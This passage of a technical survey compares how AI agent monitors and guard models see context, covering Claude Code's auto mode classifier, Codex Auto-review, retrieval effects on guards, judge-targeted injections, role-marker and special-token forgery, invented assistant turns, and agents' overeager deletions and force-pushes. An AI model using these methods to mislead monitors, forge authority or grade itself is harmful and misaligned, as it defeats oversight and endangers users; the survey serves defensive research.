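OpenAI's 90.3% and Anthropic's 83% come from different test cases and different reviewer models, so they don't show whether OpenAI's fuller view catches more overeager actions. Anthropic collected its 52 cases from real sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases, and a model may write cases that are easier to recognise than real ones. Auto mode ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Auto-review on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

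The scores also depend on which harms count. The 99.3% recall for prompt injection covers only running an attacker's code, exposing secrets and uploading data to outsiders. When Trębacz and colleagues also include destructive deletions and data tampering, recall drops to 90.2%. They argue that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block. They may be right, but someone with a different policy would count those misses as failures.

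The false alarm rates also have different denominators. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, the reviewer rejected 1% of the actions it reviewed but only 0.07% of all actions, because most actions stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. Anthropic describes its 10,000 cases only as real tool calls, and many ordinary calls never reach its classifier. OpenAI also measured its reviewer's approval rate on requests that users had already approved, so some of the 0.9% may be dangerous actions that users approved without reading.

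A fair test would give the same model both views of the same actions. Anthropic's unpublished comparison is closer to this than any comparison of the two products.

### What auto mode's misses reveal

Auto mode's results by stage are more useful than the comparison with Codex because they show how much depends on factors other than the view. The classifier's first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same input and reasons before deciding.

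| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. These account for more than half of the overeager actions that get through, although that is only about five of the 52 cases. Both stages had the same view, so missing information probably doesn't fully explain these misses.

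Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the classifier could wrongly take this as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

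The classifier already had the evidence about consent, which was in the user's messages. Showing it more of the agent's record would probably not have helped, and the agent's account of what the user wanted could have made the mistake more likely. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's prompt but found no change that did more good than harm. Under the current documentation, an approval counts only if the user names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to be force-pushed. An approval normally covers only one action.

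### Work handed to subagents

A coding agent, called the orchestrator, can delegate part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own transcript. The orchestrator writes the subagent's instructions, which appear in that transcript as user messages. A classifier that trusts user messages will then treat the orchestrator's instructions as the user's.

Suppose a user asks the agent to tidy up some old branches, which are parallel versions of the code. The orchestrator tells a subagent to delete every branch on the shared server whose name matches a pattern. The main transcript clearly shows that the mass deletion was the agent's own idea, but in the subagent's transcript it looks like an explicit request from the user, which auto mode accepts as authorisation for many dangerous actions. The stripping fails here too, because the classifier receives the agent's text labelled as the user's,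 and that label carries the most authority.

Claude Code checks the subagent's work at three points:

1. Before the subagent starts, the classifier reviews the delegated task and can block it. At this point it can still recognise the task as the agent's choice.
2. While the subagent works, its actions go through the same rules and reviews as actions in the main session.
3. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions and its final report before the orchestrator reads the report.

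The last check is necessary because a harmless task can go wrong halfway, for instance if the subagent reads a web page with a planted instruction. But the subagent's actions have already run by the time of this check. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report with a security warning in front, so the protection depends on the orchestrator acting on the warning. The check also requires the classifier to read a report written by an agent, text of a kind that Anthropic otherwise removes.

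Agents can also message each other while they work, so a check at the start doesn't cover every instruction a subagent receives. In newer versions of Claude Code, the classifier therefore reviews each message between agents before delivery.

These checks use extra reviews to solve a labelling problem. Another option would be to give the subagent's monitor both the user's original request and the delegated task, separately labelled. The monitor could then compare the two at every step, although it would have more text to read.

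### Adding facts about the repository

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users and reported that it had widened the classifier's view. Apollo Research, a company that studies AI safety, had first run a two-week test in which it inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic then gave the classifier more facts about the code repository and new rules for handling sensitive data.

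Uploading code to a repository may be routine if the repository is private, but leaks the code if it is public. A command that resets a project is harmless if the developer has saved everything, but can otherwise destroy a day's work. Before such a command runs, Claude Code now checks for unsaved changes itself and passes the result to the classifier, so the classifier doesn't need to read the agent's messages or a tool output to find out.

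After these changes, the miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of these attacks with Anthropic, so the improvement on those could just reflect adjustments to known examples. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old classifier also missed 12% of these unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 8%, so most of the gain seems to carry over to new attacks.

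It isn't clear how much of that gain came from the wider view, because the rules changed at the same time. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the changes increased false alarms, which matters because a classifier that simply blocked more often would have improved on this test too.

The new facts don't always reach the classifier. If the agent looks up whether a repository is public, a classifier request sent by Claude Code itself includes the lookup command but not the answer. The classifier treats the repository as private unless its name or location suggests otherwise. To tell the classifier that a repository is public, a user has to say so in a message or in the settings. Companies can also use their own script to attach a note to a tool's result, and the classifier reads that note. This lets them pass on a single fact without the rest of the output, provided that the script doesn't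 copy untrusted text into the note.

### The commissioned injection test

Anthropic also paid the company Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex. The testers made 720 attempts per model, running each of 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm to the user, such as the theft of private data.

| Product | Success without the reviewer | Success with the reviewer |
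|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, three Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

This result is weaker support for Anthropic's narrow view than it looks, because the test compares whole products. Without the classifier, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. If that average covers the same three models, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so the classifier could have stopped at most two attacks, and the difference between two and zero could easily be chance. Auto mode also includes a separate probe that scans tool outputs and warns the agent about suspicious text, so the classifier may not have caused even that difference.

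In Codex, attacks succeeded about 70% less often in Auto-review mode than in Full Access mode. But Full Access also removes the sandbox, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the reviewer and how much to the sandbox. The test also doesn't show that the reviewer's fuller view let the remaining attacks through, because some of the harmful actions may never have triggered a review.

The test used versions of both products from July 2026, and both have changed since. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, and that the new version could perform differently.

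### How the reviewers compare with people

For most users, the more practical comparison is between auto mode and their own reviews. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once per session, replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

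The testers had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the study suggests that a reviewer with an incomplete view can do much better than a person who can see everything but has stopped reading. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Changes since August

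Auto mode has since become the default in interactive terminal sessions on all plans, and its classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5. More importantly for what the classifier sees, Anthropic's servers now carry out many of the reviews, replacing separate requests from Claude Code. Anthropic says that tool outputs are stripped from the requests Claude Code itself sends, but doesn't say whether this also happens in reviews on the server, so developers who rely on that protection shouldn't assume it applies there.

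OpenAI gave Codex safer default settings for Auto-review with models capable of cyberattacks, according to *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026). Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that a later version, dated 18 November, reserves space in the reviewer's context for selected results of code the agent has run and reuses the reviewer's history in some reviews. The same version fixed a fault that could remove sandbox restrictions from child threads (sessions started from another session). Because Auto-review covers only requests to leave the sandbox, a thread without those restrictions could have acted without review.

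## Handling retrieved documents and tool output

Claude Code's auto mode keeps tool outputs away from its classifier, while Codex's Auto-review shows the relevant ones to its reviewer. Text from outside the conversation can cause a monitor two problems. Harmless text, such as an encyclopedia article, can distract the monitor from a harmful request next to it. Hostile text can contain instructions aimed at the monitor. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

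### Harmless documents that change the verdict

Many chat systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search a collection for passages related to the user's question and add them to the model's prompt. A monitor that gets a copy of this prompt reads the passages too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how the added passages affect a monitor's verdicts.

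The researchers collected 6,795 harmful requests from seven public test sets and retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each. A template combined each request with its passages in a prompt that began with an instruction to answer from the documents and ended with the user's question. Five guards then judged each request with and without the passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models using the Llama Guard prompt. The guards also judged replies from eight language models, and only the request shown with each reply changed.

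She and her colleagues measured the flip rate, here the share of verdicts that changed when the passages were added. A developer can measure this without knowing which verdicts are right, so it works on unlabelled traffic. But it counts corrections as well as new mistakes, so the researchers also report the share of negative flips, which turn a right verdict into a wrong one.

| | Checks on requests | Checks on replies |
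|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Share of flips that were negative | 72% | 64% |

Every request was harmful, so the correct verdict on requests was always "unsafe". For replies, the researchers labelled 150 flips by hand, 30 for each guard, so the 64% figure is less certain.

On harmful requests, a negative flip is a new miss and any other flip is a new catch. If *f* is the flip rate and *n* the negative share, the miss rate rises by

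*f* × *n* − *f* × (1 − *n*) = *f* × (2*n* − 1)

Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate, 24%, and about 90% of its flips were negative, so its miss rate rose by about 19 percentage points. The average rise across the five guards was 7.3 points.

The passages seem to push verdicts on requests toward "safe". She and her colleagues also tested 1,569 harmless requests, chosen because guards tend to flag them by mistake. Adding passages changed about 14% of the verdicts, but only a third of those changes were from "safe" to "unsafe", so false alarms fell overall. Perhaps the guards associate encyclopedic text with harmless content. To compensate, a guard that gives a score could use a stricter threshold for prompts with documents. Nobody has tested this, and it wouldn't fix verdicts that change from "safe" to "unsafe".

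One passage was enough to cause most of the flips, but further passages can still do harm. With one passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's flips were negative, so new misses and new catches nearly cancelled out. With ten, 95% were negative. Llama Guard 3 showed a smaller shift in the same direction. The passages' relevance mattered less. Most guards changed somewhat fewer verdicts on replies when the passages were random, but Llama Guard 4 changed more of its verdicts on requests.

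Two general remedies helped little. Setting the larger gpt-oss model to reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on replies. The researchers also rewrote the prompt to warn the guards about retrieved documents and tell them to ignore such documents. This lowered the flip rate for three of the five guards on requests and for all five on replies. But for four guards, negative flips made up a larger share of the remaining flips on requests.

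In this experiment, the passages were inside the "User" message, the same message the guard had to assess. The results may therefore partly reflect poor labelling, and a guard with a separate place for documents might do better. For checks on requests, a simpler fix is to send the guard only what the user typed, which the application can identify because it put the prompt together.

### Harm surrounded by filler

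That fix doesn't work if the harmful text could be anywhere in a long file or tool output. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) put short harmful samples into neutral Wikipedia text and gave the combined text to 15 guard configurations. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, average recall fell from 76% to 25%.

Another test replaced the filler with copies of the harmful sample to check whether length alone lowered recall. Recall fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the earlier loss came from the filler. In a separate test with six guards, recall was 48% on the full text, 70% on the harmful part alone, and 24% on an equal amount of random filler. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the harmful part is kept.

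These results are more consistent with those of She and colleagues than they appear. Ten Wikipedia passages are probably only about 2,000 words, near the short end of Chen and colleagues' range. Llama Guard 4, which did badly with ten passages, was also among the guards that lost recall early. Its recall fell from 56% at 256 words to 25% at about 1,000.

Chen and colleagues' main remedy is to split the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, judge each piece separately and flag the whole text if the guard flags any piece. With piece lengths tuned for each guard, this raised the average F1 of six guards from 0.65 to 0.82. Splitting also requires processing more tokens, and guards that already handled long text well gained almost nothing.

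Splitting text into pieces can also cause a monitor to miss things. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) points out that each piece alone may contain too little evidence, while the guarded model reads all of them together. Chen and colleagues' system checks the full text first and splits it only if that check finds nothing, so it keeps any detection that depends on the full text.

### Text that addresses the judge

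An attacker can mislead a judge with text that gives it new instructions, falsely states that the review is over, or supplies ready-made reasoning for a favourable verdict. The attacker only has to get this text into something the judge will read, and doesn't need access to the judge's prompt.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a vulnerability in WebArena, a benchmark that tests agents on websites. For some tasks, the software copies the agent's final answer into an LLM judge's prompt without separating it from the marking instructions. An agent can therefore change its own grade by writing its answer as guidance for the judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys this kind of attack, including one from 2024 that makes a judge select whichever response the attacker wants.

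How well an attack works depends heavily on the judge's prompt template. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) had judges choose between a good reference translation and a deliberately poor one with an attack added. The table shows how often the judges failed to choose the reference when the added text was written as if the judging task were already finished.

| Judge's prompt template | OpenChat-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
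|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 12.9% | 5.0% | 37.5% | 6.7% |
| Arena-Hard | 3.3% | 39.2% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Google Vertex | 7.1% | 27.5% | 49.2% | 73.3% |
| Li and colleagues' optimised template | 14.2% | 2.5% | 14.2% | 1.7% |

These figures include ordinary mistakes. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a judge that always chose the first translation would score 50% without any attack. Still, changing the template raised Mistral-7B's score from 37.5% to 96.25%, far more than a preference for one position could explain.

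The Arena-Hard template was the worst for Mistral-7B and the best for Llama-3.1-8B. The ranking also depends on the attack. When the added text supplied fake reasoning instead, Mistral-7B failed in 1.7% of cases with Arena-Hard and 40.8% with Vanilla.

Li and colleagues built their optimised template by changing one part of Arena-Hard at a time and keeping the changes that made OpenChat more robust. The system message contains instructions for the judge to write its own translation before judging the others, correct errors, apply stated criteria and explain its choice before giving it. The user message contains the two translations.

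The experiment doesn't establish which features make a template robust. Asking the judge for its own translation may help by giving it something to compare the others with, but Arena-Hard also asks for the judge's own answer and an explanation, and it produced the 96% failure rate. Li and colleagues write that their template consistently beats the others, but against this attack it was the worst of the four for OpenChat, the model they tuned it on. A developer therefore has to test the combination of template and judge they plan to use.

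These judges rated translations, and a safety monitor may be easier or harder to mislead. Newer models can also be misled. When GPT-5 scored single responses, attacks left the score higher than the change in quality justified in about 83% of cases, usually by a small margin.

### Leaving the text out

Whether a monitor can do without outside text depends on what it has to decide. It rarely needs retrieved documents to judge a user's request, but judging an agent's action may require the tool outputs that auto mode strips.

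*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers, one for each view. One read the outside data and the model's response, and looked for signs that the response followed instructions in the data. The other read the user's request and the response, without the data, and looked for actions that the request didn't explain. The paper describes the classifiers' performance as middling, even against attacks designed for a model with no defence, so removing the data did not solve the problem by itself.

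### Summarising or rewriting it

A developer can also have a second model shorten or rewrite the text before the monitor reads it. This may destroy the exact wording an attack depends on, but the second model has to read the hostile text and could be misled too.

There is little evidence on monitors. Caldwell and colleagues gave judges summaries of tool outputs and found little benefit, but their test included no planted instructions. Tests on agents suggest that rewriting is a weak defence. Shi and colleagues found that paraphrasing outside text was only marginally successful at stopping attacks on Gemini 2.0. *PARSE* (2026), which deals with professional documents, notes that paraphrasing also rewrites genuine statements of authority along with fake ones. A monitor may need the genuine ones to decide whether an action was authorised.

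A stricter method extracts only the data the task needs, such as a date or a price. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) notes that this fails when the agent must read the whole text, including anything planted in it, as when the user wants a summary of an email. In that case, the paper's system shows the text to a language model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the system rejects the text or removes the part that triggered the call.

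*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) uses a model that removes planted instructions and returns the rest in its original format, with a note on whether the text was safe. The note may be more useful to a monitor than the cleaned text, because a monitor that reads only the cleaned text can't tell that somebody tried to manipulate the agent.

### Marking it as data

Marking leaves the text in place but tells the model not to obey it. The best-known method is spotlighting. In the version *RAISED* (2026) describes, the software wraps every tool output in a pair of marks, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions between them. A related method, sandwiching, repeats the user's task after each tool output, which makes the prompt longer.

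Li and colleagues tested such defences on judges directly, again with translations.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 60% | 100% |
| Marks around the reviewed text | 61% | 93% |
| Sandwiching | 64% | 92% |
| Splitting the text into unusual tokens | 17% | 30% |
| Filter for improbable text | 28% | 43% |
| Separate language model as detector | 27% | 67% |

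The last column shows how well the judge kept its normal scores. For the filter and the detector, it shows the share of harmless inputs they let through. Marks and sandwiching did not help at all. Splitting words into unusual tokens stopped most attacks but made the judge much worse at judging.

Stronger encoding can have the same drawback. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. One defence surrounded the emails with marks whose random endings made them hard to forge, and replaced every space with a short random string. With long inputs, almost no attack on the small model Phi-3 succeeded, but the researchers suspect that Phi-3 could no longer process the text properly. A monitor with that problem would also miss harmful content.

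Marking can look more effective than it is when tested only against fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), fixed attacks on agents with spotlighting or sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Human attackers then found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. *PARSE* adds that marks provide no useful signal when a planted instruction reads like a normal part of the document.

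### Screening it with a detector

A detector is a separate model that checks retrieved documents and tool output for planted instructions before the agent or the monitor reads them. Many detectors are small and fast, and developers often choose one by its benchmark score. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested whether these scores predict how well a detector works on real tool outputs.

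Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model. This produced tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, replayed the same calls and labelled every output that changed as injected. The third test set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. The table shows recall at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless texts in each set. It also shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that false alarms would stop at the detector's default threshold.

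| Detector | Harmless tasks stopped | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A good score on one benchmark was a poor predictor of scores on the others. PIGuard was the best of all 15 detectors on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo, where the messages it wrongly flagged included one confirming a password change. False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that raised many on AgentDojo also tended to raise many on τ-bench.

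Training data explains much of this. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs and 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but those 53 appeared as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks whose text was in its training data and 56% of the others, so training on the text did not help when the surrounding format was new. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attack texts in Horizon-Labs's training data, but that data did include documents and tool outputs with planted instructions.

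Format also affected false alarms. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text. When Liu labelled τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false positive rate at the default threshold fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. But on AgentDojo, the correct label lowered recall at the 1% threshold from 30% to 20%. A developer should therefore measure both false positives and recall on the agent's own tool outputs.

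A general language model can also act as the detector. It is then a judge with a narrower task, so it can have the same weakness as other judges. *AgentWatcher* (2026) uses a prompt that labels the text as untrusted and instructs the model only to classify it, not to answer the user's question. Liu's two small judges, which also read the user's request, caught 54% to 78% of the attacks on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best specialised detectors. The judges' prompt asked about unwanted actions, and they missed most BIPIA attacks that requested an unrelated but harmless task.

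In Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest, a language-model judge caught many more attacks than a text classifier. The researchers replayed the first-phase attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool. Two versions of the classifier caught 60% and 68% of them, probes on a model's activations caught 76% to 95%, and the judge caught 99.4%. The judge raised no false alarms on a set of synthetic harmless emails. Many attacks read like normal work emails, which also contain instructions, so it was hard to tell them apart by wording alone.

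The 99.4% overstates how safe the judge is against people who target it, because participants wrote many of the replayed attacks to beat other defences. In the contest scenario that required stealing data from GPT-4o-mini's inbox, 32% of the teams that attacked the judge eventually got past it. The share was 44% for the probe, 53% for marking, 60% for the classifier and 17% for all the defences together. Across the contest, teams that beat the judge made an average of 506 unsuccessful submissions before their first success, compared with 89 for the classifier. A service that notices repeated failures would therefore have more chances to stop an attacker before they got past the judge.

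These tests put the detector in front of an agent. If a developer uses a detector only to clean the monitor's copy of the text, a false alarm won't stop the user's task, but it may remove evidence the monitor needs. The developer could instead replace the flagged text with a note giving its source and the fact that a detector flagged it. The monitor could then take the suspected attack into account without reading it.

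## Marking who said what

In the email session, a request to send the summary to an outside address is legitimate if it comes from the user and an attack if it comes from a web page. The monitor therefore needs labels that show where each piece of text came from. An attacker may be able to forge those labels, and even a genuine label helps only if the monitor relies on it.

### Five ways to label a speaker

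| Label | Who could forge it | How software can prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Plain words, such as "User" and a colon | Anyone whose text enters the transcript | Change any text in a message that looks like a label |
| Fixed delimiters, such as a marker line around each message | Anyone who knows the format | Generate a new random marker for each request |
| Structured data, such as JSON with a role field | Anyone, if the software pastes text in without encoding it | Build the structure with a proper encoder and accept only known roles |
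| Special tokens | Anyone, if the tokenizer turns matching text into these tokens | Encode messages so that no text can produce a special token |
| A role signal in the token embeddings | Nobody who controls only text, if the application sets the roles | Take roles from the application's records, not from the text |

Escaping means changing characters in a message so that they no longer match the format's own markers. It works only if the escaping rule fits the format. Handlebars, a template tool, can escape characters that have a special meaning in web pages, such as angle brackets. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines the effect of this escaping when developers flatten a chat with several roles into one string. A role marker made of other characters can pass through unchanged. Developers can check for this without running a model, because it depends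 only on the escaping rule and the marker's characters.

JSON escaping is more reliable because the encoder puts a backslash before any quotation mark inside a message, so the message can't end its own field early. A program that parses the result always recovers the original messages and roles. A language model instead reads the JSON as tokens and infers the structure, so it may still mistake a convincing imitation of an entry inside a message for a real one.

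Random markers have a similar limit, because an attacker may not need an exact match if the monitor accepts anything that looks like a message boundary. An attacker can't realistically guess a marker with 16 random hexadecimal characters, which has about 18 billion billion possible values. The software should generate the marker after the untrusted text arrives and shouldn't reuse one the agent has seen, because the agent could repeat it.

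### When ordinary text becomes a special token

Ordinary text can often produce special tokens, though it shouldn't be able to. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) tested 256 tokenizers from widely downloaded open-weight chat models. With default settings, every tokenizer produced at least one real special token when a user message contained the matching text.

The usual advice is to switch on an option that encodes special tokens in messages as ordinary text. With the option on, 56.6% of the tokenizers were still open to forgery, because it covers only tokens that the model's files declare as special. Many models' files don't declare the markers for tool calls, tool outputs and reasoning. The tokenizers still open to forgery included 50 of the 59 from Qwen but none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

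Yang and colleagues propose a fix that doesn't depend on these declarations:

1. The software makes a second copy of the tokenizer that has no way to turn text into a special token.
2. It fills in the chat template with placeholders where the messages will go.
3. It converts the markers that the template itself wrote directly into special tokens.
4. It encodes everything else, including the messages, with the second tokenizer.

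A filter that deletes or replaces the markers also stopped all 16,415 variations the researchers tried, but it damages the message. When they asked models to copy, count or redact markers in a text, accuracy was 2.2% after deletion, 23% to 24% after replacement and 59.9% with their own method. With no defence it was 8.5%, because the genuine tokens disrupted the models' answers. A monitor also loses the evidence of an attack, as it does when tool outputs are cleaned.

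Preventing forgery at the token level doesn't stop imitations from misleading models. The researchers put the same unwanted instruction behind different markers and measured how often five models followed it.

| What introduced the instruction | Success with default tokenizer | Success when text can't produce special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
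| A forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| A forged tool output | 33.1% | 7.4% |
| A forged system turn | 46.9% | 68.0% |

The marker's appearance mattered much more than the token for a forged user turn. The fix even made forged system turns more effective, perhaps because the instruction then stayed inside a genuine user message.

These models had no instruction to be careful, though. The token mattered much more when the system message instructed them to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plain instruction then succeeded 4.1% of the time, while a forged user turn succeeded 98.3% of the time with genuine special tokens and 50.0% without them.

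Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the token more carefully in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. They gave agents tool outputs with identical text but encoded the forged markers as either special tokens or ordinary ones, controlling for the number of tokens. Using ordinary tokens lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four model families. On Qwen3-8B the difference was only 8 points, but it rose to 50 when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning. Apparently, reasoning allowed the model to accept the forged turn based on its text alone.

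A developer who runs an open-weight monitor should therefore close this gap, especially for tool outputs, but can't assume the monitor will ignore what is left. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker could search for ordinary tokens that a model represents similarly to its special tokens.

### Turns that never happened

An assistant marker doesn't prove that the model wrote the message. Many AI services don't store conversations, so the client (the program on the user's side) sends the whole history with each request. That history can include assistant messages the model never wrote, and the chat template gives them the same markers as real ones.

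Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) describes this as a design weakness in many services. An invented assistant turn can make a harmful request look like a continuation of something the model already agreed to. According to Microsoft, such attacks worked against most leading models, but not against products that keep the conversation on the server.

Invented turns are a particular problem for a monitor that reads the full history. A client could add earlier messages that make a request look innocent, or leave out the ones that reveal its purpose. The monitor would then judge a conversation that didn't take place, and having more context could make its verdict worse.

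But conversation histories supplied by the client also have ordinary uses. OpenAI's *conversation state* shows developers how to write alternating user and assistant messages themselves. Developers also shorten old conversations or import them from other products. A monitor that flagged every altered history would therefore raise many false alarms.

A service can check a history in two main ways. It can store the history itself, as OpenAI does when a developer refers to a conversation by its ID, or it can sign the history with a secret key and check the signature when the client sends it back. Neither method helps much against someone running an open-weight model, because that person controls everything the model reads.

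Some services already sign part of the record. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes a signature that shows whether Claude generated a block of reasoning. For some accounts and models, Anthropic also rejects a request if the client has changed the system prompt, tools or messages that came before such a block. But the request goes through if the client drops the affected blocks, so the check doesn't prove that every assistant message is genuine.

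A monitor can work with an imperfect history if the uncertain parts are labeled. The service could compare each assistant message with its own logs and label the ones it can't match as "supplied by the client". The monitor could then use those messages as context without treating them as evidence of what the model did. A match confirms only that a message was sent, and the claims in it may still be false.

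### Why a correct label may not be enough

A model may also misjudge who wrote a text when nobody has tampered with its labels. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, developed a way to measure which role a model internally assigns to a text:

1. They collected ordinary web text that wasn't written as a conversation.
2. They wrapped each passage in five different role tags, for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool.
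3. They ran a model on all five versions and recorded its activations for each token.
4. They trained a linear probe to predict the role from those activations.

All five versions contain the same text, so the probe can learn only the effect of the tags. For a token *t* with activations *h*ₜ, the reasoning score is the probability the probe gives to that role:

reasoning score(*t*) = P(reasoning | *h*ₜ)

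The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b about gardening. The table shows the probe's average score for the text that the model originally wrote as reasoning.

| Tags around the conversation | Reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

With the correct tags, the user's and the assistant's text scored only 3% and 5%, so the probe could clearly distinguish the roles. But the reasoning-style text scored about the same whichever tags it had. It scored only 2% for the user role when it was inside user tags.

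The effect also appeared outside reasoning, in user text from 200 real conversations, across four models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. Text written by users still scored 76% to 88% as user text when it was inside tool tags, and never more than 20% as tool output.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether this confusion predicts successful attacks. They hid the same unwanted command in web pages, using 212 different framings, and asked an agent to summarise the pages. Across 1,000 tests, attack success rose from 2% where the command scored lowest as user text to 70% where it scored highest. Differences between commands can't explain the rise, but the framing may still have affected the agent in ways other than the perceived role. The paper's own attack, which imitates a model's reasoning, provides more direct evidence that style matters, because it worked much less often after the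 researchers changed its style.

### Whether monitors would make the same mistake

All of these models were acting on their input. A monitor reads a transcript in order to judge it, and nobody seems to have published the same measurements for monitors. For the result to carry over, several things would have to hold:

- *The style has to reach the monitor.* A summary or a list of extracted facts may remove it.
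- *The monitor has to trust style over the transcript's labels.* Many monitors, like Llama Guard, get plain-word labels inside one user message. This could make the labels easier to ignore, but it could also lead the monitor to treat everything as quoted text.
- *The monitor's training must not have corrected the problem.* In ordinary conversations, style and label nearly always agree, so a guard model trained on them has little reason to learn which one to trust.
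- *The mistake has to affect the verdict.* The author hardly matters if the question is whether a reply contains instructions for making a weapon. It matters a great deal if the question is whether the user authorised a payment.

The last condition suggests that monitors of agents have more to fear from role confusion than monitors of harmful content do.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave models a task closer to a monitor's, asking whether a passage in a conversation came from a tool. In one test, they pasted several real messages into a single message, so the style was misleading. In another, they used random web text, which gives no clue to its author, and surrounded part of it with imitation role markers.

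The models made mistakes in both tests. Imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading style hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was more often fooled by style. Ye and colleagues' account, in which style dominates, is therefore too simple as a general rule. Zhan and colleagues' results also suggest that markers are a separate source of authority.

Edelman and colleagues tested attacks that combine both cues, drawing the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool so that neither looked more suspicious. The attacker's task succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5% of the time. The attacker could insert any unescaped text into a tool output, so a well-built application may be harder to attack.

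### Comparing the perceived role with the true one

The software that assembles a model's input has access to the true source of every message. If it can also determine which source the model attributes each message to, it can flag any message where the two differ.

The simplest method is to ask the model. Edelman and colleagues found that this worked well except when the injected text also included instructions for how to answer. Gemma 4 31B missed almost all such text, and Qwen3.5-27B missed it in about three-quarters of cases. A developer who asks a judge to work out who wrote a passage should expect the same problem.

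A role probe avoids the question by reading the model's activations. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on fake conversations made of random tokens, with no attacks. If the probe indicated that the model represented part of a tool output as something else, the system flagged it. At false positive rates below 1%, this method caught more impersonation attacks than probes trained on examples of attacks.

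In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) got weaker results when they adapted role probes to detect prompt injections in general.

| Detector | Model | AUROC, successful attacks | AUROC, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
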